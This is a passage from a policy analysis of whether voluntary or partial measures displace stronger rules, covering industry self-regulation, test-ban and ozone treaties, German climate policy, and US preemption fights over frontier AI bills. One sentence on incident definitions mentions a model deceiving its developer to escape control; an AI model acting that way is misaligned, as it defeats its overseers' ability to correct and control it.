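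Cooperative programmes do not always lead regulators to inspect less. In *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, Stafford studied government help for companies trying to comply with hazardous waste rules. State programmes appeared to reduce inspections of the smallest waste producers, but she found no sign that states inspected less in response to federal help.

### Threats and outside checks

England's first salt programme is the best candidate for a voluntary scheme that worked. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) found that daily salt intake fell by 0.175 grams each year between 2003 and 2007. The study had no comparison group, but the salt content of cereals and biscuits also fell, which is direct evidence that companies changed their products. The programme still missed its goal of reducing average intake to 6 grams a day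 by 2010.

Comparing the Responsibility Deal with the salt programme before it is about as close as these studies come to a test of legislative threats, because the country, the industry and the problem were the same. But the government removed the threat of regulation at the same time as it gave companies control over later targets and let them report on their own progress. Any of these changes could have slowed the fall in salt.

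The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, assesses how safely companies run their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice disclosed an assessment to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees's evidence is a detailed case study with no comparison group of companies outside the scheme.

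| Programme | Who set the targets | Who checked | Threat or penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English salt programme, 2003–10 | Government agency | Government agency | Ministers threatened regulation | Salt intake fell but missed the goal |
| Responsibility Deal, from 2011 | Increasingly the companies | Companies reported on themselves | No sanctions | Fall in salt intake slowed |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company | Companies graded themselves | Expulsion, never used for poor performance | No extra cut in pollution; fewer accidents |
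| 33/50 | EPA | Companies' reports of their releases | None for missing targets | Effect on pollution disputed |
| Nuclear institute | Industry body | Industry body, with a regulator behind it | Regulator could close a plant | Successful, according to Rees |

Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The table fits his view, but it contains only five programmes. The two with the best results had both a threat and checks by someone other than the company, so the table can't show whether either would be enough alone. The accident results for Responsible Care also suggest that a programme with neither can sometimes do good.

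Responsible Care later became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that, after researchers publicised the members' poor record, the industry replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme began requiring independent certification of all participants in 2005. King says that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. A weak voluntary scheme can lead to a stronger one, at least when outsiders have the data to show that the first version is failing. The pollution studies of Responsible Care end in 2001 or earlier, so they don't show how much certification helped.

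### From factories to frontier developers

Companies tend to pledge what they already do, and this finding applies most easily to AI because it doesn't depend on anything specific to the food industry. King and Lenox's explanation of Responsible Care may also apply. They argue that the chemical industry was protecting its shared reputation more than the environment, and that a trade association can do this by changing what people think without changing what its members do. AI companies also share a reputation, and outsiders find it even harder to judge their conduct than that of chemical companies.

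These methods work poorly for frontier AI. King and Lenox could compare members with more than a thousand other companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves researchers with no comparison group. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and most have made similar promises. Even if one stayed out, it would differ from the others in so many ways that comparing them would reveal little about the effect of joining.

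Measurement is a more serious problem. A chemical factory reports its releases in pounds, chemical by chemical, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries without such records. AI developers report no equivalent annual figure for how dangerous their models are. They do disclose incidents, but a rise in disclosed incidents could mean that models are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder. If a voluntary AI programme were failing as Responsible Care did, researchers might not be able to prove it, and the industry would then be under less pressure to accept outside certification.

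Rare disasters are even harder to study. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could detect a change in chemical accidents because they had 14 years of records from almost 3,000 plants. A handful of AI developers might go many years without a catastrophe even if their programme was useless, and a catastrophe could still happen under a good one.

The 33/50 result also can't be applied directly to AI. The EPA was already inspecting factories, so researchers could count the visits that participants no longer received. Frontier developers have few routine government inspections to lose. If pledges weaken oversight of AI, they will mostly do so by preventing inspections that would have begun later, which will not appear in any record.

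Having few companies could also be an advantage. The nuclear institute dealt with few operators, and each stood to suffer from an accident at another's plant. Frontier developers are in a similar position. But regulation shielded nuclear operators from much of the competition that AI developers face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also close a plant, much as the three bills before Congress would let the government block a model.

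## Historical cases in which a partial measure came first

The studies of salt and toxic chemicals measured what companies did under weak programmes. But the displacement of stronger safeguards happens in legislatures and treaty talks, often over decades, and historians trace it through votes, testimony and the promises politicians made to get a deal. In four well-documented cases, on nuclear tests, the ozone layer and climate change, a partial measure came first, and the outcomes differed widely.

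### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. The two superpowers stopped testing that November, but the Soviets resumed in September 1961. According to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, the Americans feared that they could not detect small tests without inspectors on Soviet soil. In July 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave up his demand that a treaty cover underground tests. On 5 August the three governments signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. They promised in the preamble to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests, but set no date.

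American testing did not slow down after the treaty. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though the earlier total was lowered by a pause in testing that lasted nearly three years. In 1970, I. F. Stone reported in *The New York Review of Books* figures he got from the Atomic Energy Commission, which showed 98 American tests before the treaty and 210 in the seven years since. But the commission counted only the tests it had announced, and outside monitors thought the true number could be up to twice as large. The commission's count of Soviet tests fell from 126 to at most 38, although a Swedish monitoring station detected about twice as many after the treaty.

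The deal that secured ratification is better evidence that the treaty itself encouraged underground testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, supported the treaty only after President Kennedy promised them "safeguards", among them a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19. General LeMay told senators that the military budget would probably rise as a result. Not all of the arms build-up that followed came from this deal, since Stone acknowledges that the plan to have 1,700 missiles by 1966 dated from 1961.

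Public pressure for a full ban collapsed. In 1959, 64% of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Stone thought the campaign had relied on parents' fear of radioactive strontium in their children's milk, and that the danger of war could not move people in the same way once the fallout stopped.

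Boyer gives the treaty only part of the blame. It made the danger seem smaller and put the tests out of sight, but relations with the Soviet Union were also improving, nuclear power was making the atom seem more benign, and nuclear strategy had become too technical for most people to follow. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many activists were exhausted. The two polls are six years apart, with the Cuban missile crisis in between, so the 48-point fall does not measure the treaty's effect.

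Still, the treaty removed the part of the danger that ordinary people noticed, and a partial measure could plausibly weaken demand for a stronger one in this way. Similarly, a law that addressed the AI harms voters notice most might weaken support for rules on catastrophic risks.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not open for signature until 1996. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* reported in 2013 that more than 180 countries had signed it but that it was still not in force.

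Defenders of the 1963 treaty point out that it achieved its purpose. Ploughshares says that people's exposure to fallout fell towards natural levels, though underground tests still sometimes released radioactive gas across borders (National Security Archive, 2013). The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* that the treaty also proved arms control was feasible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and later agreements helped cut the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,500.

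But the cuts came much later, and Wittner credits popular pressure as well as treaties. That pressure had to be rebuilt, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes a new wave of protest in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals won the support of up to 80% of the American public.

A full ban on nuclear testing probably had little chance in 1963, after five years of failed talks and with the military demanding concessions even for a partial ban. Critics who say the partial ban displaced a full one have a stronger case about the years just after the treaty, when a full ban would have needed an active movement and little of the movement remained.

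### The ozone treaties

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was much weaker than the test ban. It committed governments to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information about the ozone layer, but it set no limit on any chemical. The stronger measure under discussion was a binding limit on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. Governments adopted one in September 1987, in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. According to the World Trade Organization's dates, this was a year before the convention came into force.

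The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

Two chemists had argued in 1974 that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but nobody could prove it until the late 1980s. In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention, British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That discovery might have produced a binding treaty even without the convention, but the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* credits the convention with providing a secretariat and a legal framework for the negotiations.

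Substitutes made the cuts cheaper, and chemical companies with a replacement to sell had a reason to want CFCs restricted. One group of substitutes, HCFCs, also damages the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, and the protocol's members later restricted them too.

The protocol's rules also made it easy to tighten. Its members must review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the latest scientific, technical and economic assessments. If they can't agree unanimously on deeper cuts to a chemical already covered, a qualified majority can adopt them, and the cuts bind every member without a new round of ratification. In 1995 the members lowered one part of the cap on HCFCs from 3.1% to 2.8% of a country's 1989 CFC consumption. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that they did so on the basis of these assessments.

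This is good evidence that scheduled review can cause tightening. Supporters of deeper cuts could reopen the subject without waiting for a crisis, and no single government could block them, which eases the problem of the comfortable status quo in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model. But the reviewers kept finding that the damage was serious and the alternatives affordable. If they had found the reverse, opponents could have used each review to argue for leaving the limits alone.

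Partial measures on CFCs achieved little for years before 1985. The European Community adopted controls in 1980 and 1982 that covered only two of the chemicals, and its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* calls them "of limited effect". The German aerosol industry agreed in 1977 to use less of the chemicals and did so, but the country's total CFC production had not fallen by the late 1980s, according to *The Rise and Fall of Voluntary Agreements in German Environmental Policy* (Töller, 2013). The government banned CFCs in sprays in 1991, 14 years after the first agreement.

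### German industry's climate declaration

In the early 1990s the German government was considering a tax on carbon and energy, and an ordinance requiring companies to use their waste heat. The European Environment Agency's case study *Declaration by German Industry and Trade on Global Warming Prevention* describes how the government began threatening both measures in December 1994, when it needed something to show at a climate conference in Berlin the following spring. In March 1995 the main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by "up to" 20% between 1987 and 2005.

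The government then announced that it would not introduce the tax and the ordinance, as Watanabe and Mez (2004) report in *The Development of Climate Change Policy in Germany*. Industry almost certainly intended this. The European Environment Agency lists avoiding the two measures among companies' main reasons for taking part, and says some associations hesitated because they feared ending up with both a declaration and a tax.

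Industry gave up very little in return. Associations often chose targets they knew would be easy. Public criticism led to a revision in 1996, which dropped the words "up to", moved the base year to 1990 and brought in an independent institute to check the results. But Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that industry had already met most of its revised 2005 commitments by 1994 and 1995. Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, found no significant departure from the earlier trend in the cement industry, the only one with adequate data.

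The tax might have failed even without the declaration. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised leading industrialists that he would not introduce one while in office. The heat ordinance had already been under debate for eight years, and Töller notes that officials struggled to write technical rules to suit every type of plant. She also describes a government keen to prove to business that it was serious about deregulation. The declaration may have given Kohl a respectable reason for a decision he already preferred.

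His coalition lost the election of September 1998. The Social Democrats and Greens who replaced it passed an ecological tax reform in March 1999, by 332 votes to 299, and it took effect on 1 April. The initial rates were 2 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour of electricity, an extra 6 pfennigs per litre of motor fuel and an extra 4 per litre of heating oil, according to Mehling's *Germany's Ecological Tax Reform*. The tax outlasted the coalition that introduced it and was still in place 20 years later.

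The delay between the declaration and the tax was four years. A new government introduced the tax, and the declaration played no obvious part in that decision. Watanabe and Mez attribute the tax to the Greens' presence in the coalition and the Social Democrats' wish to reduce the social insurance contributions that made workers expensive to employ.

For manufacturers, the companies the declaration most concerned, the outcome was closer to abandonment. They paid a fifth of the normal electricity tax rate above a small threshold. The government froze their tax rates on heating fuel and offered refunds if the new taxes cost them much more than they saved on social insurance. ZEW's *The Resumption of the Ecological Tax Reform* concluded that this compensation considerably weakened the incentive to save energy. The Irish Times' *Germany considers reforms to 20-year-old 'eco-tax'* reports that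 about 90% of the total energy tax comes from petrol and diesel.

Industry and the government updated the declaration in November 2000. The International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts* (2017) says that, in exchange for deeper cuts, the government would postpone regulation and take industry's contribution into account in the eco-tax. Many German factories and power stations first faced a carbon price in 2005, when the European Union's emissions trading scheme began.

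The declaration probably wasn't the only reason for this leniency. Mehling puts the exemptions down to protests from interest groups and worries about German companies' ability to compete abroad, which would have existed without the declaration. Germany was not unusual. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

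### Subsidies before carbon prices

A partial measure can also create companies that want a stronger one. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, observe that most subsidies and industrial policies for clean energy came before carbon prices. They argue that this order helped in California and the European Union because the early support built up businesses with an interest in cutting emissions and made clean technology cheaper, so a carbon price met less resistance.

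*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) turns this observation into a method called policy sequencing. A government identifies the barriers to a stricter policy, such as high costs or the fear that other countries will do nothing, and then chooses its current policies to remove them. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) uses the political scientist Nina Kelsey's term "green spiral" for the result, in which a growing clean energy industry supports stricter climate policy, which in turn makes the industry grow further.

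German wind power shows the early part of the spiral. From 1991, a law required grid operators to buy renewable electricity at set prices. With the help of federal subsidies, wind capacity grew about 42-fold between 1990 and 1998. In 2000, despite opposition from power companies and the economics ministry, parliament passed a more generous law that also offered fixed prices for solar power and biomass.

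It is harder to show that subsidies led to carbon pricing. The wind industry had been growing for eight years when Germany introduced its eco-tax, so the timing is consistent with a link. But Watanabe and Mez attribute the tax to party politics and the cost of pensions, and do not mention wind companies among its promoters.

Several countries did not follow the predicted order, which shows that early subsidies are neither necessary for a carbon price nor enough to secure one. Finland and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before they had large wind or solar industries to lobby for them. The United States has had a federal tax credit for wind power since 1992, but three decades later it had no national carbon price. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create one, but the Senate never voted on it. Australia set a renewable energy target in 2001 and put a price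 on carbon in 2012, then repealed the price two years later after a change of government.

Meckling and colleagues themselves warn that subsidised companies may make excessive profits and that a country may become locked into its early choices. Legal Planet adds that subsidies become costly as the interest groups behind them grow. Those groups may also find it more worthwhile to defend the subsidy than to campaign for a carbon price.

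The mechanism depends on businesses that would profit from the next step. An AI disclosure law creates few such businesses. Public funding for independent testing might create more, since companies that test models would gain from a law that made testing compulsory.

### Comparing the cases

| Partial measure | What happened to the stronger measure | Review dates | Who gained from the partial measure | Public concern afterwards |
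|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996; not in force by 2013 | None scheduled | People exposed to fallout; the military, which won a promise of more underground tests | Fell sharply; revived in the late 1970s |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Binding CFC limits in 1987; later a full phase-out | At least every four years from 1990, under the 1987 protocol | Researchers and negotiators; makers of substitutes gained from the limits that followed | Remained high after the discovery of the ozone hole |
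| German climate declaration, 1995 | Energy tax in 1999, with large reductions for manufacturers | Regular monitoring after 1996; revisions in 1996 and 2000 | Companies that avoided the tax and the heat ordinance | Critics won a revision, and the Greens entered government in 1998 |
| German renewable energy support, 1991 | Energy tax in 1999; European carbon price in 2005 | Several reviews before the 2000 law | Wind power companies | Mattered less, because companies also lobbied |

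The military and German manufacturers stood to lose from the stronger measure, and each gained something valuable from the weaker one. In the ozone and wind power cases, some companies could expect to profit from further tightening. This may explain much of why the outcomes differed, but the cases also differ in public concern, cost and the state of the science, and four cases are too few to separate these influences.

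These cases do suggest that review alone is not enough. The German declaration had regular monitoring and two revisions, but the associations set their own targets, so a finding that the targets were too easy did not oblige anyone to change them. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, could impose deeper cuts on a reluctant country.

We can't tell from these cases how often partial measures displace stronger ones, since historians study cases where something notable happened afterwards. Suppose that out of 1,000 partial measures, 20 blocked a stronger law, 80 led to one and 900 made no difference. A list of two famous examples of blocking and two of progress would make those outcomes look equally common and leave out the usual result. A critic could just as easily fill the list with cases like the American cigarette labelling law of 1965, which barred states from requiring stronger warnings.

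Whether a partial measure seems to have worked also depends on when the study ends. Germany's energy tax looked abandoned in 1998, but a year later it was clear that it had only been delayed. A study of the Vienna Convention that ended in 1986 would have found no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, because those came with the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

Töller traced 13 histories of German environmental regulation that involved voluntary agreements, and seven of them ended in binding rules. Where the first agreement had taken effect, those rules took between three years (for a toxic wood preservative) and 18 years (for used batteries) to arrive. She deliberately chose the most interesting and complex cases, so her results don't show how often voluntary agreements lead to binding rules. She also found that the government rarely replaced an agreement because it had failed, and that European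 law often forced the change. By the time Germany banned asbestos, builders had already stopped using it under a voluntary agreement, so the ban changed little in construction.

German industry made more than 100 of these agreements. A researcher could draw a random sample and check what had happened to each one ten years later. That would show how often binding rules followed, but not how many would have come sooner without the agreements.

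## Legal texts that rule out stronger measures

German industry's climate declaration left parliament free to pass an energy tax four years later. Preemption, by contrast, stops a lower level of government from passing stronger laws of its own.

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can leave the courts to identify conflicts, or it can write a clause that lists what states may not do. Suppose a federal law gives AI companies 15 days to report a dangerous incident. A state can still require a report within three days if the federal deadline is a floor, meaning that states may set stricter rules. If the deadline is a ceiling, states can't adopt a three-day rule or enforce one they already have.

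### The cigarette warning of 1965

In 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule requiring companies to state on cigarette packages and in advertisements that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer. Before the rule took effect, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of July 1965, which required only a line on the package: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health".

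The act also stopped anyone else from requiring more. The relevant section, quoted in FindLaw's copy of *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a 1992 Supreme Court case, allowed no other required statement about smoking and health on any package, and none at all in advertisements for correctly labelled cigarettes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act's two declared purposes were to inform the public and to protect commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" rules.

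The ban on FTC-required warnings in advertisements ran until the end of June 1969. As that date approached, the FTC revived its proposal, the federal communications regulator proposed taking cigarette commercials off the air, and California's Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising. Congress responded with a second act, dated 1 April 1970 in the official notes on GovInfo. It strengthened the package warning and banned broadcast advertising from January 1971. It also widened the bar on states, which could no longer impose any requirement or prohibition on cigarette advertising for health reasons. The FTC got warnings into the remaining advertisements in 1972 through settlements with the companies.

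Packages did not mention cancer until the mid-1980s, about 20 years later than the FTC's rule would have required. Since 2009, a federal agency has been able to require additional or different warnings, according to the United States Code's *Preemption* section. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the same section now lets states limit the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising but not its content. States still can't require their own package warnings.

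Two stronger measures were already in progress when Congress blocked them. The FTC had issued a rule, and one chamber of California's legislature had voted for an advertising ban. Either might have failed anyway, since the tobacco industry disputed the FTC's power to issue its rule and California's other chamber might have rejected the ban.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years, without creating a federal safety duty in place of those laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote the provision as a condition on broadband grants, because Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of this kind of budget bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state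 lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The moratorium would have prevented California and New York from enforcing their frontier AI laws until 2035. That month, a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill as the most significant recent state proposals on frontier AI. The first two became law before the end of the year.

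President Trump kept up the effort in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

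An executive order can't override a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal law already in force. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this objection at every stage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He raised it again in July 2026, when the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a federal scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

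A lawsuit alone may be enough to weaken a state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notifying people. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, before the executive order, so federal pressure was at most part of the reason.

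On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a nonbinding framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A draft bill that Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released the same month would have overridden state laws only where they conflicted with it, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes. Even Republican proposals therefore differed considerably on preemption.

### The Great American AI Act

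Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Unlike the moratorium, the draft proposed a substantial federal programme, including safety testing, independent audits, transparency reports and whistleblower protections. It would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

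In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the clause. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that states could still have regulated how people use AI and kept their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said the clause would cover a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Federal rules would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

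Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the preemption clause. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but said its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". He wanted Congress to fix the draft and pass it.

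A three-year bar on stronger state laws matters more if the danger might come soon. In the earlier five-year example, holding out for a testing law with a 20% chance of passing was worth 16. If that law is one state's but would in practice protect the whole country, a federal disclosure law that bars it for three years is worth only 12.6, even if the state still has a 20% chance of passing it when the bar expires. If the same total values are spread over 20 years, the federal law is worth about 21 and holding out 19. But holding out is again worth more if the risk that Congress makes the bar permanent is above about 13%.

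Obernolte and Trahan's draft offered more than disclosure, so the trade is more attractive than in this example. The bar also left Congress free to pass its own testing law during the three years.

### The FRONTIER Act before and after November

The two sponsors split their draft into 11 bills. In the summer, the House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

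The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that grow with a company's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Larger companies would have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed private body called an independent verification organisation. Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

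These duties go well beyond disclosure, but the assessors would apply a fairly permissive test. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a model with large enough benefits could pass despite a substantial risk.

The July version barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable account, presents this limited scope as an answer to critics of the June draft, since states would generally keep their authority over how companies deploy AI and how people use it. But the bar may have been harsher in one respect, because Trahan's summary doesn't mention the three-year limit. The word "new" suggests that existing state laws would survive, yet the summary lists SB 53 and RAISE, both already law, among the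 clause's targets.

The July version would also have restricted the federal government. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. A bill introduced the same day by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them.

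On 19 November Trahan released the new summary that turned this ceiling into a floor, which would preempt only weaker state laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not yet released the full text.

A floor requires someone to decide which law protects people more, which can be hard. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with the state laws. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was wider because it didn't require actual harm, but also narrower because it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The July bill included those cases. If a court had to compare the two definitions as a whole, either side could argue that its own was more protective. Comparing them duty by duty would be easier, but companies might then have to follow parts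 of both laws.

### The MONITOR and SAFE proposals

Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before models are released. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would have independent verification organisations examine the models, whereas SAFE would use government evaluators.

This difference affects how quickly a stronger safeguard could start working. In comments on a similar blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an approval requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with new models. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry that doesn't yet exist.

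SAFE would let the government demand more of companies than the other two would. As Hashim and colleagues explain, CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grew and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. It could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published only a discussion draft, so they can still change all of this before introducing a bill.

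None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies had urged the Senate not to let Congress trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The coalition's other main demand was mandatory safety standards set by the government, which the revised FRONTIER Act doesn't contain.

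| Text | Federal duty offered | State power removed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | None | Enforcing most laws aimed at AI | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | None for developers | None directly; lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | In force |
| White House framework | A "minimally burdensome" standard, for Congress to write | Whatever Congress chose to override | A recommendation |
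| Great American AI Act | Testing, audits and transparency | Regulating how companies build models, for three years unless renewed | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | New duties in three areas | In committee when last reported |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent assessment; no binding safety standards | Only laws weaker than the federal act | Summary released 19 November |
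| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | None over stronger laws | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, safety standards and liability | None over stronger laws | Discussion draft |

A ceiling could return during negotiations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Republicans or Trump may therefore want something in return for their votes or his signature, and preemption is an obvious demand.

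Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a federal ceiling. But in December 2025 he was willing to let federal rules displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". Democrats who hold that view might accept a ceiling if the federal law were strong enough.

### The case for one set of rules

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued for uniform national standards instead of what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls a fifty-state patchwork. A company that faces several state laws may have to report the same incident under different definitions and deadlines, and pay lawyers to track every change in those laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced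 in 2025, of which 131 became law.

The association's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the estimate depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the few laws on frontier safety apply only to very large companies. The Carnegie Endowment's review found that these laws share important features, so the extra cost of complying with several of them is probably small for now. It could grow if states began to require different tests.

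The better argument is that one state's rules can affect people in other states, and Congress represents them all. Developers usually release one model for the whole country, and training a separate version for California would be very expensive. If California required approval before release, it could delay a model for people in Texas, who have no vote in California.

This objection grows stronger as the state law becomes more demanding. Most people in Texas wouldn't mind if California made a company publish its safety plan, but they might well mind if California blocked a product they wanted. The state laws that would do the most for safety are therefore also the hardest to defend as state laws.

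But the argument for uniformity supports national rules whether they are strict or lax. If a federal law required testing and barred states from going further, companies would have one set of rules and states would have little left to add. If the law required only disclosure, the same bar would still give companies uniform rules, but it would also stop states from requiring testing. AI Now's warning about a weak federal law applies to this second case.

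### Safe harbours and codes of practice

A law can discourage stronger safeguards without mentioning the states, by giving companies a safe harbour. Normally, a company that obeys every regulation can still lose a negligence case if a court finds that reasonable care required more. A safe harbour protects the company from legal liability if it meets a stated standard.

Suppose an extra round of testing would cost a developer $10 million and prevent an expected $30 million of harm to other people. If the developer expects to pay for that harm, it has good reason to run the tests. But if a safe harbour protects it from liability and the standard doesn't require the tests, it saves $10 million by skipping them. A weak standard with a safe harbour can therefore make a company less careful than it would have been with no standard. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related argument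 about its blueprint, that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a company's other duties consequences.

The cigarette laws were meant to give the country uniform warnings, but they came to partly protect companies from claims that those warnings were inadequate. In *Cipollone*, the Supreme Court held that the second act barred smokers from suing over the lack of stronger warnings in later advertising. The 1965 act had not blocked such lawsuits, and smokers could still sue for fraud.

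The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a safe harbour that covers assessors but not developers. If a model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the licensed organisation that assessed it, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an assessor that had followed its obligations and the federal guidance could not be guilty of it.

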